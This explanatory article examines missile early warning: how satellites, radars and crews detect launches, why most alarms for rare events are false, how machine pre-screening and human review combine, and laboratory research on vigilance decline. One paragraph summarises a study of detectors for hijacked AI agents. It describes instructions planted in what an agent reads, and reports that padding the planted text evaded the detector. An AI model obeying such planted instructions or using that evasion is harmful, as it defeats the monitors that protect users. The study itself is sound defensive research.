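# People watching for rare events: missile early warning, false alarms and machine pre-screening

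## How missile warning works and what its watchers are asked to do

Missile early warning uses satellites and radar to detect missile launches early enough for a government to act before the missiles land. Like airport screeners searching X-ray images for bombs or radiologists searching mammograms for cancer, the people who do this work watch a continuous stream for something that almost never appears. People do this badly, and when the event is rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. One remedy is to have a machine sort the stream first, so that a person reviews only what it flags. Researchers can test whether this improves outcomes in a hospital or laboratory but not in a real nuclear attack, so the evidence for missile warning has to come from other kinds of watching and from the record of past false warnings.

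### From launch to decision

The United States has watched for launches from orbit since 1970, when it launched the first Defense Support Program satellite. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the last two satellites of that design retired in September 2026. The country now relies mainly on the Space Based Infrared System, which has six bus-sized satellites 36,000 kilometres up, according to The National (2024). They detect heat, especially from the exhaust of a rising missile. A fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) describes two sensors, one that sweeps the earth continuously and one that can dwell on a chosen region. The satellites send the ground both their raw measurements and the events that their on-board processors have picked out.

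A missile produces exhaust only while its engines burn, which for a Russian ballistic missile is four to seven minutes, according to Blair (2019) in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. Then the missile coasts, and large ground radars have to find it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, lists radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and England. Hayes worked from the 2011 warning instruction of U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, and parts of that instruction may be out of date. The Greenland radar has a warning crew of three, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury*.

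Infrared sensors detect heat and radars detect radio echoes, so what causes a false alarm on one seldom causes one on the other. Glare from the sun can resemble a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo of a warhead. The military therefore requires a warning to appear on both kinds of sensor, a rule it calls dual phenomenology. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), normally nobody takes significant action until a second source has verified the satellite's report, but early and substantial evidence from a single source can be enough. The rule also depends on the radars surviving. Gen. Stephen Whiting, head of U.S. Space Command, said in August 2026 that Iran had hit key radars during that year's war, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'*.

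Missile warnings pass through a crew between the sensors and the commander. At Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the satellite data arrive, software forms tracks from the detections and sounds a tone when something looks like a missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* reports that an operator then checks the object's trajectory and flight profile, a second experienced operator at the next seat verifies the judgement, and the crew notifies an operations centre, which works out who is in the danger area. The crew does much of this aloud. A visitor for the BBC's *'Sparring in space'* heard one person shout "Launch Yemen!" and the whole room answer "Copy, launch Yemen."

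The 2011 instruction divides this work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from the background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means deciding, from the missile's direction and location, whether it threatens anyone the United States protects. Notification means reporting to the command centres. To guard against slips, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. Hayes notes that a site commander may drop the second action in a crisis.

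Commanders then confer. In the 1985 account, the Pentagon's command centre opened a "Missile Display Conference" whenever the sensors detected a foreign launch, and the director on duty at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, told the others whether it threatened North America. These conferences were routine, while more serious ones, held to evaluate a possible threat, were less common. Only six of the more serious ones led to a full threat assessment conference in the years around 1980 covered by Hayes's table, which draws on a naval thesis.

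For a Russian attack with land-based missiles, Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed the sequence minute by minute.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plume; the data go to the warning crews |
| 4 | Crews must report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call in advisers |
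| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight; crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president's order goes out, and launch crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The crews have about three minutes to make their first judgement, and they make it before any radar can detect the missiles. The president may already be on the phone by the time data arrives from a second sensor. Independent confirmation can therefore help prevent a mistaken launch, but it comes too late to stop the crews from raising a false alarm.

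Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best, compared with Blair's estimate of seven. An analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) starts with a flight time of just under thirty minutes and subtracts the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning, assessment and decision together. All of these figures are reconstructions by outside analysts, since there is no real case to time. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight.

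Russia also has infrared satellites and a ring of ground radars, but much less is publicly known about its crews' procedures and timings. A briefing from the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, describes Blair's argument that the United States and Russia both came to keep their land-based missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, and that Russia continued to do so after the Cold War. A false warning in Russia is therefore as dangerous as an American one.

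### What the crews see every day, and what they have never seen

Missile launches are common. Whiting (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, told the Senate that American sensors had detected and tracked over 6,000 of them worldwide in 2025. About a decade earlier, an Air Force colonel quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said a typical year had over 300 missile events and over 10,000 other "events of interest". The two officers may not have counted the same things, but wars in Ukraine and the Middle East account for a good part of any rise. The satellites also detect thousands of explosions, fires and plane crashes a year, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*.

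For a crew at Buckley, this comes to between six and twenty missiles in an uneventful shift, a figure Hayes takes from a 2025 video about the base. Brown (2026) reports in *How UK space command is helping the US detect Iranian missiles* that the British squadron at RAF Fylingdales, the radar station in Yorkshire, has tracked about 4,000 launches a year since Russia invaded Ukraine, and many more since the American war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. In Forces News' *Ballistic missile spike ramps up threat facing UK troops deployed overseas*, Air Commodore Darren Whiteley, the interim head of UK Space Command, gives much smaller numbers, describing a rise from between one and three firings a month to volleys of 20, 30 or 40. He was talking about warning for British forces abroad, which probably explains the gap.

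The launches now come in bursts. On 13 April 2024 Iran sent some 300 missiles and drones towards Israel, more than 150 of them missiles according to Ayre's *Seconds Matter* (2026), and that October it fired nearly 200 more. In the twelve-day war of June 2025 it launched over 500 ballistic missiles at Israel. One officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in roughly these words, that hearing the alert tone 300 times will give you nightmares for life. The crews coped, but a speaker in the magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* said that the warnings of Iranian launches had suffered from "latency" and "mistyping", meaning that some came late and some put a missile in the wrong class.

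Missile warning crews do two jobs that look alike. Several times a shift, they decide whether a hot spot is a missile and where it is heading, and events soon show whether they were right. They must also be ready to recognise an attack on North America, which they have practised only in drills because no one has ever fired nuclear missiles at the American homeland. Success at the first job is weaker evidence about the second than it looks, because the best-documented barrages were expected. Operators in April 2024 knew that Iran had promised to retaliate, and the crew that tracked the missiles fired at al-Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 had advance notice. Neither case tested how a crew would judge a lone, unexplained report on a quiet night.

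### Right and wrong alarms

A kitchen smoke alarm illustrates the vocabulary. Suppose that over ten years a household burns toast or fills the kitchen with steam 500 times, and has one real fire. The alarm sounds for the fire and for 20 of the 500 harmless events. The fire is a *hit*, but it would have been a *miss* if the alarm had stayed silent. The 20 harmless events that set off the alarm are *false alarms*, and the 480 that didn't are *correct rejections*.

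The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all these occasions that were the real thing: 1 in 501, or about 0.2 per cent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that were real: 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The alarm was right on 481 of the 501 occasions, but when it sounds, the cause is probably toast. The same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

Two more terms describe the detector. Its *criterion* is the amount of smoke needed to set it off. Raising the criterion reduces alarms from toast, but the detector may then miss a slow, smouldering fire. Lowering it has the opposite effect. *Sensitivity*, which psychologists write as d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the detector distinguishes fire from toast, wherever the criterion is set. Only greater sensitivity can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" to mean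 the share of real cases found.) Both terms also apply to a person watching a screen.

Strategic Command calls the two errors a "false report" and a "mission failure." A false report is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the rules for release, and a mission failure is a qualifying missile event that the operator did not release. The trade-off between them is adjustable, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated."

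Where to set the criterion depends on the harm that misses and false alarms would do. Brown reports that British troops at Akrotiri in Cyprus have nine minutes to take cover after an Iranian launch, and a false alarm interrupts a meal. Commanders in such regions have therefore chosen what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. For an attack on the homeland, the instruction requires warning that is both timely and "unambiguous", because a false alarm could start a war. A miss could also be catastrophic, so a strict criterion doesn't remove the danger. Every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States so far has been false, so the positive predictive value to date is zero, but a crew can't conclude from this that the next warning will be false.

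### Three ways to divide the watching

In the oldest arrangement, a person watches the raw sensor data. Don Murray's June 1955 magazine article described the Air Force crews who watched radar for Soviet bombers, and The Saturday Evening Post's *A Minute Asleep Could Mean a City Destroyed* retells his account. The crews worked at secret stations in places such as the Rockies and a Tennessee mountaintop, staring at a screen for hours in case a blip appeared that should not be there. The Air Force supplied cheerful curtains, excellent food and pinball machines, but almost no one re-enlisted. Murray called the work "vitally important—and deadly monotonous". The Air Force wanted intelligent and imaginative people for it, but they are the people who get bored soonest in such a job.

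Today's crews work in the second arrangement, in which a machine filters and a person reviews. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present warning systems as semi-automated, with technology helping to detect and track possible launches and people interpreting what it finds. The software does the continuous watching and determines which signals reach the crew, so no tone would sound for a launch it failed to flag. This arrangement is called pre-screening, and it has a human in the loop as long as nothing of consequence follows without a person's approval.

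It is less clear whether the change has cured the boredom. A lieutenant at Buckley told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the importance of the mission makes it "hard to lose focus", but that is one officer's account, from an interview the service arranged. Murray's portrait is a journalist's impression, and neither source includes a count of the signals the watchers caught.

In the third arrangement, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Automatic emergency braking in a car works this way, and some air-defence weapons can. The operator may see the same alert as under review, the second arrangement, but under review no action follows if the operator doesn't respond.

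## Why most alarms for a rare event are false

In the smoke-alarm example, one event in 501 was a fire, and so was one alarm in 21. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the second figure for any detector. Call the base rate p, the share of real events that set off an alarm H (the hit rate), and the share of harmless events that do so F (the false-alarm rate). Then:

positive predictive value = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

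Suppose a fraction p of events are real, and alarms are raised for a fraction H of the real events and a fraction F of the harmless ones. Hits then make up pH of all events, and false alarms make up (1 − p)F. When p is tiny, almost every event is harmless, so even a small F can produce far more false alarms than there are real events.

### A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system examines 10,000 events a year and a real attack comes once a century. Its detector flags 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of everything else. In a century it examines a million events, one of which is an attack. It almost certainly flags the attack, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless events. The crew gets about 100 alarms a year, and each has about one chance in 10,000 of being real. An officer who dismissed every alarm for thirty years would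 have about a three-in-four chance of never being wrong.

Nobody can measure p for a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* defines probability as a degree of belief, which allows an estimate without data on past attacks but means that two people can disagree about how likely the same alarm is to be real. Someone who expects an attack once in a thousand years should give the alarm one chance in 100,000 of being real.

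The same effect appears in real detectors. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested software that looks for hijacked AI agents. These agents are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email, and an outsider can hijack one by planting instructions in the material it reads. Researchers often grade such detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. One detector in the study reached 0.879, and at its working threshold it flagged 77 per cent of attacks and 19 per cent of harmless sessions. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, only 7.6 per cent of its alerts would be real, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. The overall score doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend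 on the base rate. In the eleven published evaluations that the team audited, attacks made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases, and none varied that share.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless event. The detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary sessions but 39 per cent of harmless sessions chosen to look like attacks, so at the same 2 per cent prevalence its positive predictive value could be from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent. For a missile warning crew, a forest fire and a Russian test launch are both harmless, but the test launch looks much more like an attack. An opponent can also lower the hit rate. When Abbasi and colleagues padded the planted text with 1,200 extra characters, the share of attacks flagged fell from 77 to 3 per cent.

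### What a second check adds

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an alarm is real are the odds of an attack before the alarm, multiplied by H ÷ F. In the invented example H ÷ F is 99, so one alarm raises the odds from one in a million to about one in 10,000. If a second detector with the same rates also fires, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds rise by another factor of 99, to about one in 100. A third such detector brings them to roughly even. Requiring all three to fire would mean missing about 3 per cent of attacks.

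Independence means that when a harmless event sets off one detector, the other is no more likely than usual to fire. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real if there is also a fault that sets off every detector at once. Each detector's total false-alarm rate stays at 1 per cent.

| Detectors that agree | No shared fault | Shared fault causes 1 in 1,000 false alarms | Shared fault causes 1 in 10 false alarms |
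|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Two | 1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Three | 49% | 8% | 0.1% |

In the last column, the shared fault causes about 1,000 triple alarms a century, and adding more detectors with the same fault would not prevent any of them. Even a shared fault that causes only one in a thousand false alarms, which testers could easily overlook, removes most of the benefit of the third detector.

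The military's rule of independent confirmation deals with faults in the sensors but does less about faults in how their data is later handled. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the four main command posts of the time, which all received data directly from the satellites and some coastal radars. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed the results to the other three posts. The four posts could therefore agree simply because they were all relying on NORAD's analysis. Similarly, the second operator at Buckley can catch a colleague's mistake, but both are looking at the same data.

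A crisis can also be treated as a second confirmation of an attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account of NORAD's Cold War practice, which in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (estimates of how likely an attack was). Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence, so one false alarm from a satellite during a tense week could have counted as a confirmed attack. This has some logic, because a crisis does raise the base rate, and a hundredfold rise would improve the odds as much as a second detector. But a crisis raises the odds for every alarm that week, so it can't help anyone tell true alarms from false ones. The size of the rise is also a guess. Blair adds that in a nuclear crisis NORAD was prepared to treat even an unexplained sensor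 outage as a positive indication, in case saboteurs had caused it.

### Where to set the criterion

Signal detection theory, from which the terms sensitivity and criterion come, includes a formula for the best criterion. *Lessons lost the watching*, a review of vigilance research, calls the theory normative because it describes how a person should decide, which gives a standard for judging real watchers. The formula is:

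best criterion β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in an attack than without one. A watcher should report an event when this ratio exceeds β. Each cost is the extra harm from a wrong decision compared with the right one.

The hypothetical detector, which catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives false alarms on 1 per cent of other events, has a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.65 if its evidence follows bell curves. The table assumes that sensitivity and one attack per million events, and shows where the best criterion falls depending on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

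| A miss is this many times as costly as a false alarm | Best β | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 99% | 100 a year |
| 10,000 | 100 | 91% | about 5 a year |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 26% | one in about 1,700 years |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 5% | one in about 600,000 years |

The first row shows the original detector, whose setting is best only if missing an attack is a million times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the best setting leaves three in four attacks unreported. The exact figures in the lower rows are unreliable because they depend on the extreme tails of the bell curves, where nobody has data.

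The formula gives no usable answer for nuclear warning, because it depends on the ratio between the enormous harm of a false alarm and that of a miss, and people can defend very different ratios. One might argue that the warheads will land whether or not anyone reports them, so a miss loses only what the warning would have saved, such as bombers that could have taken off. Someone else might answer that an enemy who expected a miss would be more likely to attack. The base rate is also unknown, and a tenfold change in it changes β tenfold.

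The harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens after it. A crew's false report leads to a conference, while a president's mistake could lead to a war. It therefore makes sense for the crew to use a low criterion and the president a very high one, as long as the people in between judge the evidence again rather than simply pass the report on. The formula also assumes that the only options are to report or stay silent. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) analyse a warning decision in which the analyst can also wait until more is known. In missile warning, waiting uses up minutes that the president may need.

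Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American policies, ranging from launching only on impact to launching on warning. They proposed a way to calculate each policy's probability of causing an accidental strike and of leaving the country unable to respond to a real attack. A government can use these probabilities to compare the policies, but it still has to decide which risks to accept, because the method doesn't assign a value to how bad either error would be.

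### A machine filter followed by a person

*Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that the same measures work for a person, a machine or the two together. In pre-screening, the person sees only what the machine flags, so an event leads to a report only if both flag it. Their hit rates therefore multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates.

If 100 of 100,000 events are real, prevalence is 0.1 per cent. A machine filter that passes 95 per cent of the real events and 1 per cent of the others sends the reviewer 1,094 events, of which 95 are real. Prevalence among these is 8.7 per cent, so about one in twelve events the reviewer sees is real, instead of one in a thousand. The table assumes that the reviewer catches 90 per cent of real events, wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, and makes errors independent of the machine's.

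| Arrangement | Events the person examines | Real events found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Filter, then person | 1,094 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Same filter with a lower criterion, then person | 5,094 | 89 | 250 | 26% |
| Both examine everything; either can raise an alarm | 100,000 | 99 or 100 | 5,944 | 1.6% |

The filter removes 99 per cent of the work and of the false alarms, but the filter and reviewer together find fewer real events than the person alone. To match the person alone, the reviewer would have to catch about 95 per cent of the real events the filter passes on, instead of 90. People may well do better when real events are less rare, and the experiments in later sections test whether they do. Parallel reading, in the last row, misses almost no real events, but the person still has to examine the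 whole stream.

Real errors are rarely independent, because a faint target is hard for both machine and person to detect. If the real events that the filter drops are mostly ones the person would have missed anyway, the series arrangement misses fewer real events than the table shows, and parallel reading catches fewer. Shared errors about harmless events do more damage. A reviewer who makes all the same mistakes as the filter would accept all 999 harmless events in the pile as real.

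The third row uses the same filter, with the same sensitivity but a lower threshold, so it now passes 99 per cent of real events and 5 per cent of the rest. A reviewer can reject a false alarm that the filter passes but can't recover a real event that it blocks, which favours a low threshold. But the reviewer also gets almost five times as many items, and may check each one less carefully when busy. The classic analysis of this problem, *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), modelled an operator and an automated monitor watching partly correlated, noisy channels. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the machine the best results on its own, but Sorkin and Woods found that this wasn't the best threshold for the pair. They concluded that designers could gain a great deal by taking the operator's workload into account when choosing it.

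Missile warning combines these arrangements. The software and the crew work in series. Either satellites or radars can start a conference, so they work in parallel at that stage, but both normally have to agree for a high-confidence assessment in peacetime.

### How much skill the reviewer keeps

These tables treat the person's ability as fixed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, September 2026) examines what happens to that ability over the years as the machine improves. In its model, a person sees the machine's evidence and also judges the case directly. When the two sources are independent and the person weighs both properly, the squares of their d′ values add up. In one example, the person's d′² is 2.71 and the machine's is 6.25. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the person alone detects 50 per cent of errors, and the two together detect 91 per cent.

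The organisation in the model pays for practice, and skill fades without it. The better the machine, the less extra human skill adds while the machine is working, so a manager who only minimises total cost buys less practice. With the weakest of three machines, the organisation keeps up full practice and detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the machine works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. With the strongest, it drops practice altogether. Detection rises to 99.3 per cent while the machine works but falls to 21.5 per cent when it first fails, not much better than untrained people would manage. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the strongest machine still leaves fewer errors undetected than the weakest (8.8 per cent against 15.0), so the manager isn't being careless. But during failures, 41 per cent of errors get through with the strongest machine, against 23 per cent with the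 weakest.

Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. In Gan and Gan's model, if skill fades by 10 per cent a period and new training needs four periods to take effect, an organisation must start with 37 per cent more skill than it needs. Accepting more false alarms helps at once. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent in the model lifts detection at the moment of failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. Gan and Gan chose the parameters for these simulations, and they acknowledge that existing field evidence doesn't isolate the mechanism. Missile warning crews also differ from the modelled organisation because they see launches daily, which keeps them in practice at recognising missiles, but much less so at working without the software. American rules for nuclear reactor operators deal with a similar gap by requiring a minimum number of shifts each quarter and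 yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

Several analysts have tried to calculate how often false warnings would lead to war. Marsh used NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, which list 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. Marsh counted only the six as false alarms, or about one a year. An earlier simulation by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey had counted all the evaluation conferences, which with NORAD's figures would make the rate more than 150 times as high. Marsh objected that the number of evaluation conferences had grown because of more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules for calling conferences.

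Marsh then compared two policies. If a warning from one kind of sensor were enough to launch, a president could face that decision about once a year. If both kinds had to agree, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to launch. For a half-hour missile flight, the second alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. With alarms arriving at random once a year, the chance of that is 27 minutes divided by the number of minutes in a year. Marsh calculated an expected wait of at least 19,467 years and concluded that an accidental American launch would "probably never" happen under the second policy.

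That figure depends on the assumption that the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor report, the wait would be about a century. Marsh left sabotage and human error out of the calculation and didn't test the assumption of independence, which the six false alarms give reason to doubt. According to the thesis, the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. This suggests a fault somewhere between the sensors and the commanders, where reports from different sensors come together. Because the sites' displays showed no launch, the crews could settle the matter by asking the sites.

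Barrett and colleagues built a fuller model of inadvertent nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to war, and ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median chance of such a war was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders never believe a warning outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 per cent.

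The range is wide because some of the most important inputs are close to guesses. One is the chance that a leader would launch after a false warning had passed every earlier stage. The team had no cases from a crisis and only one from a quiet period, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off Russia's warning system and the leaders decided not to launch. The formulas in the paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) give an average launch probability of one in two when there are no cases, and one in three when there is a single case that ended without a launch. About half of the estimated risk comes from quiet periods and so depends directly on the one-in-three figure.

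Other assumptions are open to question but hard to replace. The model uses NORAD's alarm rates from 1977 to 1983, because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s, and applies them to Russia as well. It also treats its inputs as uncorrelated unless one explicitly depends on another. It allows for leaders being more ready to believe an alarm in a crisis, but not for false alarms becoming more common at the same time, which could happen because forces move about and sensors may fail or come under attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate also reduces the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because fewer past alarms mean less evidence that officers handle them well.

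The absence of a war is weak evidence about any of this. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war, from 1975 to 2012, could rule out only an average risk above about 8 per cent a year. Extending the count to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, there would be an almost even chance of going 37 years without such a war.

The model is more useful for comparing policies, because many of the same guesses go into the estimate for each policy. It assumes that crews resolve a false alarm in 3.5 minutes on average, with a few alarms taking much longer, so about 42 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved after three minutes, but only 0.3 per cent after twenty. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast leave crews the least time to resolve an alarm, so the team modelled an agreement to keep those submarines far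 away. If both countries kept to the agreement and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, without any improvement in sensors.

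## Laboratory experiments on long watches

The calculations so far used a fixed hit rate for each watcher, but people on watch detect fewer signals as time passes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the Second World War. They still disagree about what causes it, and some doubt that it matters much outside the laboratory.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They had trained extensively and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the U.S. National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In 1943, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

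Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and built a simplified version of their job. An observer watched a pointer step round a plain white dial, much as the beam sweeps round a radar screen. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and the observer had to report each double jump. Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

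Hundreds of later experiments found the same pattern. According to the National Academies, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. On very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within a few minutes. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individual watchers' performance rarely declines so smoothly.

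Signals that count as rare in these experiments are still far more frequent than those missile warning crews usually see. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three early laboratories that all used about 30 signals an hour, or one every two minutes.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break restored performance, as did a telephone call in the middle of the watch or telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes, in a short history of the subject, adds that shorter work periods helped, as did amphetamines for a while. A telephone call is too brief to rest tired eyes, so eye strain is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. The failure of urging suggests that people can't stop the decline just by deciding to try harder.

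Even very short interruptions can help. In another early experiment, people watched for double jumps on a clock like Mackworth's and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and reacted more slowly to the light as the watch went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both changes. On average, people detected the most double jumps and made the fewest false reports when they reacted fastest to the light, which suggests that a single state of alertness affected all three.

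### Sensitivity or criterion?

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them. Lowering the criterion again can restore a crew's earlier performance only if the crew hasn't lost sensitivity.

The psychologist Donald Broadbent argued in 1961 that a change in the criterion explained why correct reports declined during a watch, because false reports often fell too. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory then found no fall in sensitivity when people watched for slightly brighter flashes of light. But Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity did fall when people watched for pauses in the smooth movement of a clock hand. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed several dozen such studies and found that the criterion rose consistently. Sensitivity fell much less often, and by about 20 per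 cent when it did.

Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that whether sensitivity fell during a watch depended on the task. In some tasks, the watcher sees or hears everything needed for the judgement at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In others, the watcher must compare each event with a remembered standard, as when both lights are dimmer than usual. Parasuraman had people listen either for a tone inside a burst of noise, which required no remembered standard, or for a tone slightly louder than usual, which did. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, as they would if the criterion was rising. Sensitivity fell only when people relied on memory and the sounds came fast. Earlier studies also fitted this rule, although some tasks that combined memory with fast events produced no loss of sensitivity.

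See and colleagues tested the rule in 1995 by pooling 138 conditions from 42 studies. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods by a measure of the random variation in scores. The average effect was about 0.7, and most conditions showed some loss. For tasks that involved memory and a physical signal such as brightness, the average was 0.38 when events came slowly and 0.72 when they came fast, as Parasuraman would have expected. But the largest average, 0.91, came from slow tasks with physical signals and no need for memory, where the rule predicts no loss. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that watchers lose sensitivity in many more situations than researchers had believed.

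Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses might come from the way researchers measured them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain how this can happen in *Beyond detection rate*. A loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. But someone who makes almost no false alarms at the start can't make noticeably fewer later, so a stricter criterion shows up only as fewer hits and looks like a loss of sensitivity.

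For example, suppose a watcher has a true d′ of 4 throughout and sees 300 harmless events in each of two periods. The criterion rises between the periods, and hits fall from 84 to 69 per cent. The watcher most likely makes no false alarms in either period. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers often substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm. The measured d′ then falls from 3.9 to 3.4, although the watcher's ability hasn't changed.

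To get round this, Thomson and colleagues made false alarms more likely. People watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, the names of animals without four legs, as often as targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the team counted responses to every word, but not when it compared only targets with lures. The criterion rose in both analyses.

Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that the task was unsuitable for measuring either quantity and that the analysis didn't capture how the two change. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's team ignored large parts of the literature. In a replication, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), the original result reappeared with corrected measures of signal detection but not with the traditional ones. This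 supports the narrower claim that conclusions about sensitivity can depend on the choice of formula.

### Lapses of attention

Both sides had assumed that the watcher was still paying attention. Someone who is daydreaming or has dozed off reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. In the standard formulas, this is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

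McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the three causes in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. They varied the signal's strength and plotted how often people reported a signal at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an inattentive watcher misses even obvious signals. The curves of 99 young adults changed in all three ways between the first and last parts of a visual task.

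Later work has mostly confirmed the criterion shifts and lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez applied the method to existing data from 553 people. An earlier analysis of those data had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but the team used the curves to attribute it to lapses. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani had found a loss because their task required people to remember a standard, and the memory became less exact. This explanation would fit Parasuraman's rule.

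*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes a tougher test. Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute through moving visual noise, conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The results were decisive evidence against such a loss, and the researchers traced an earlier finding of lost sensitivity to a badly specified model. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), who had registered their plan in advance, also found that criterion shifts and lapses explained most of the decline.

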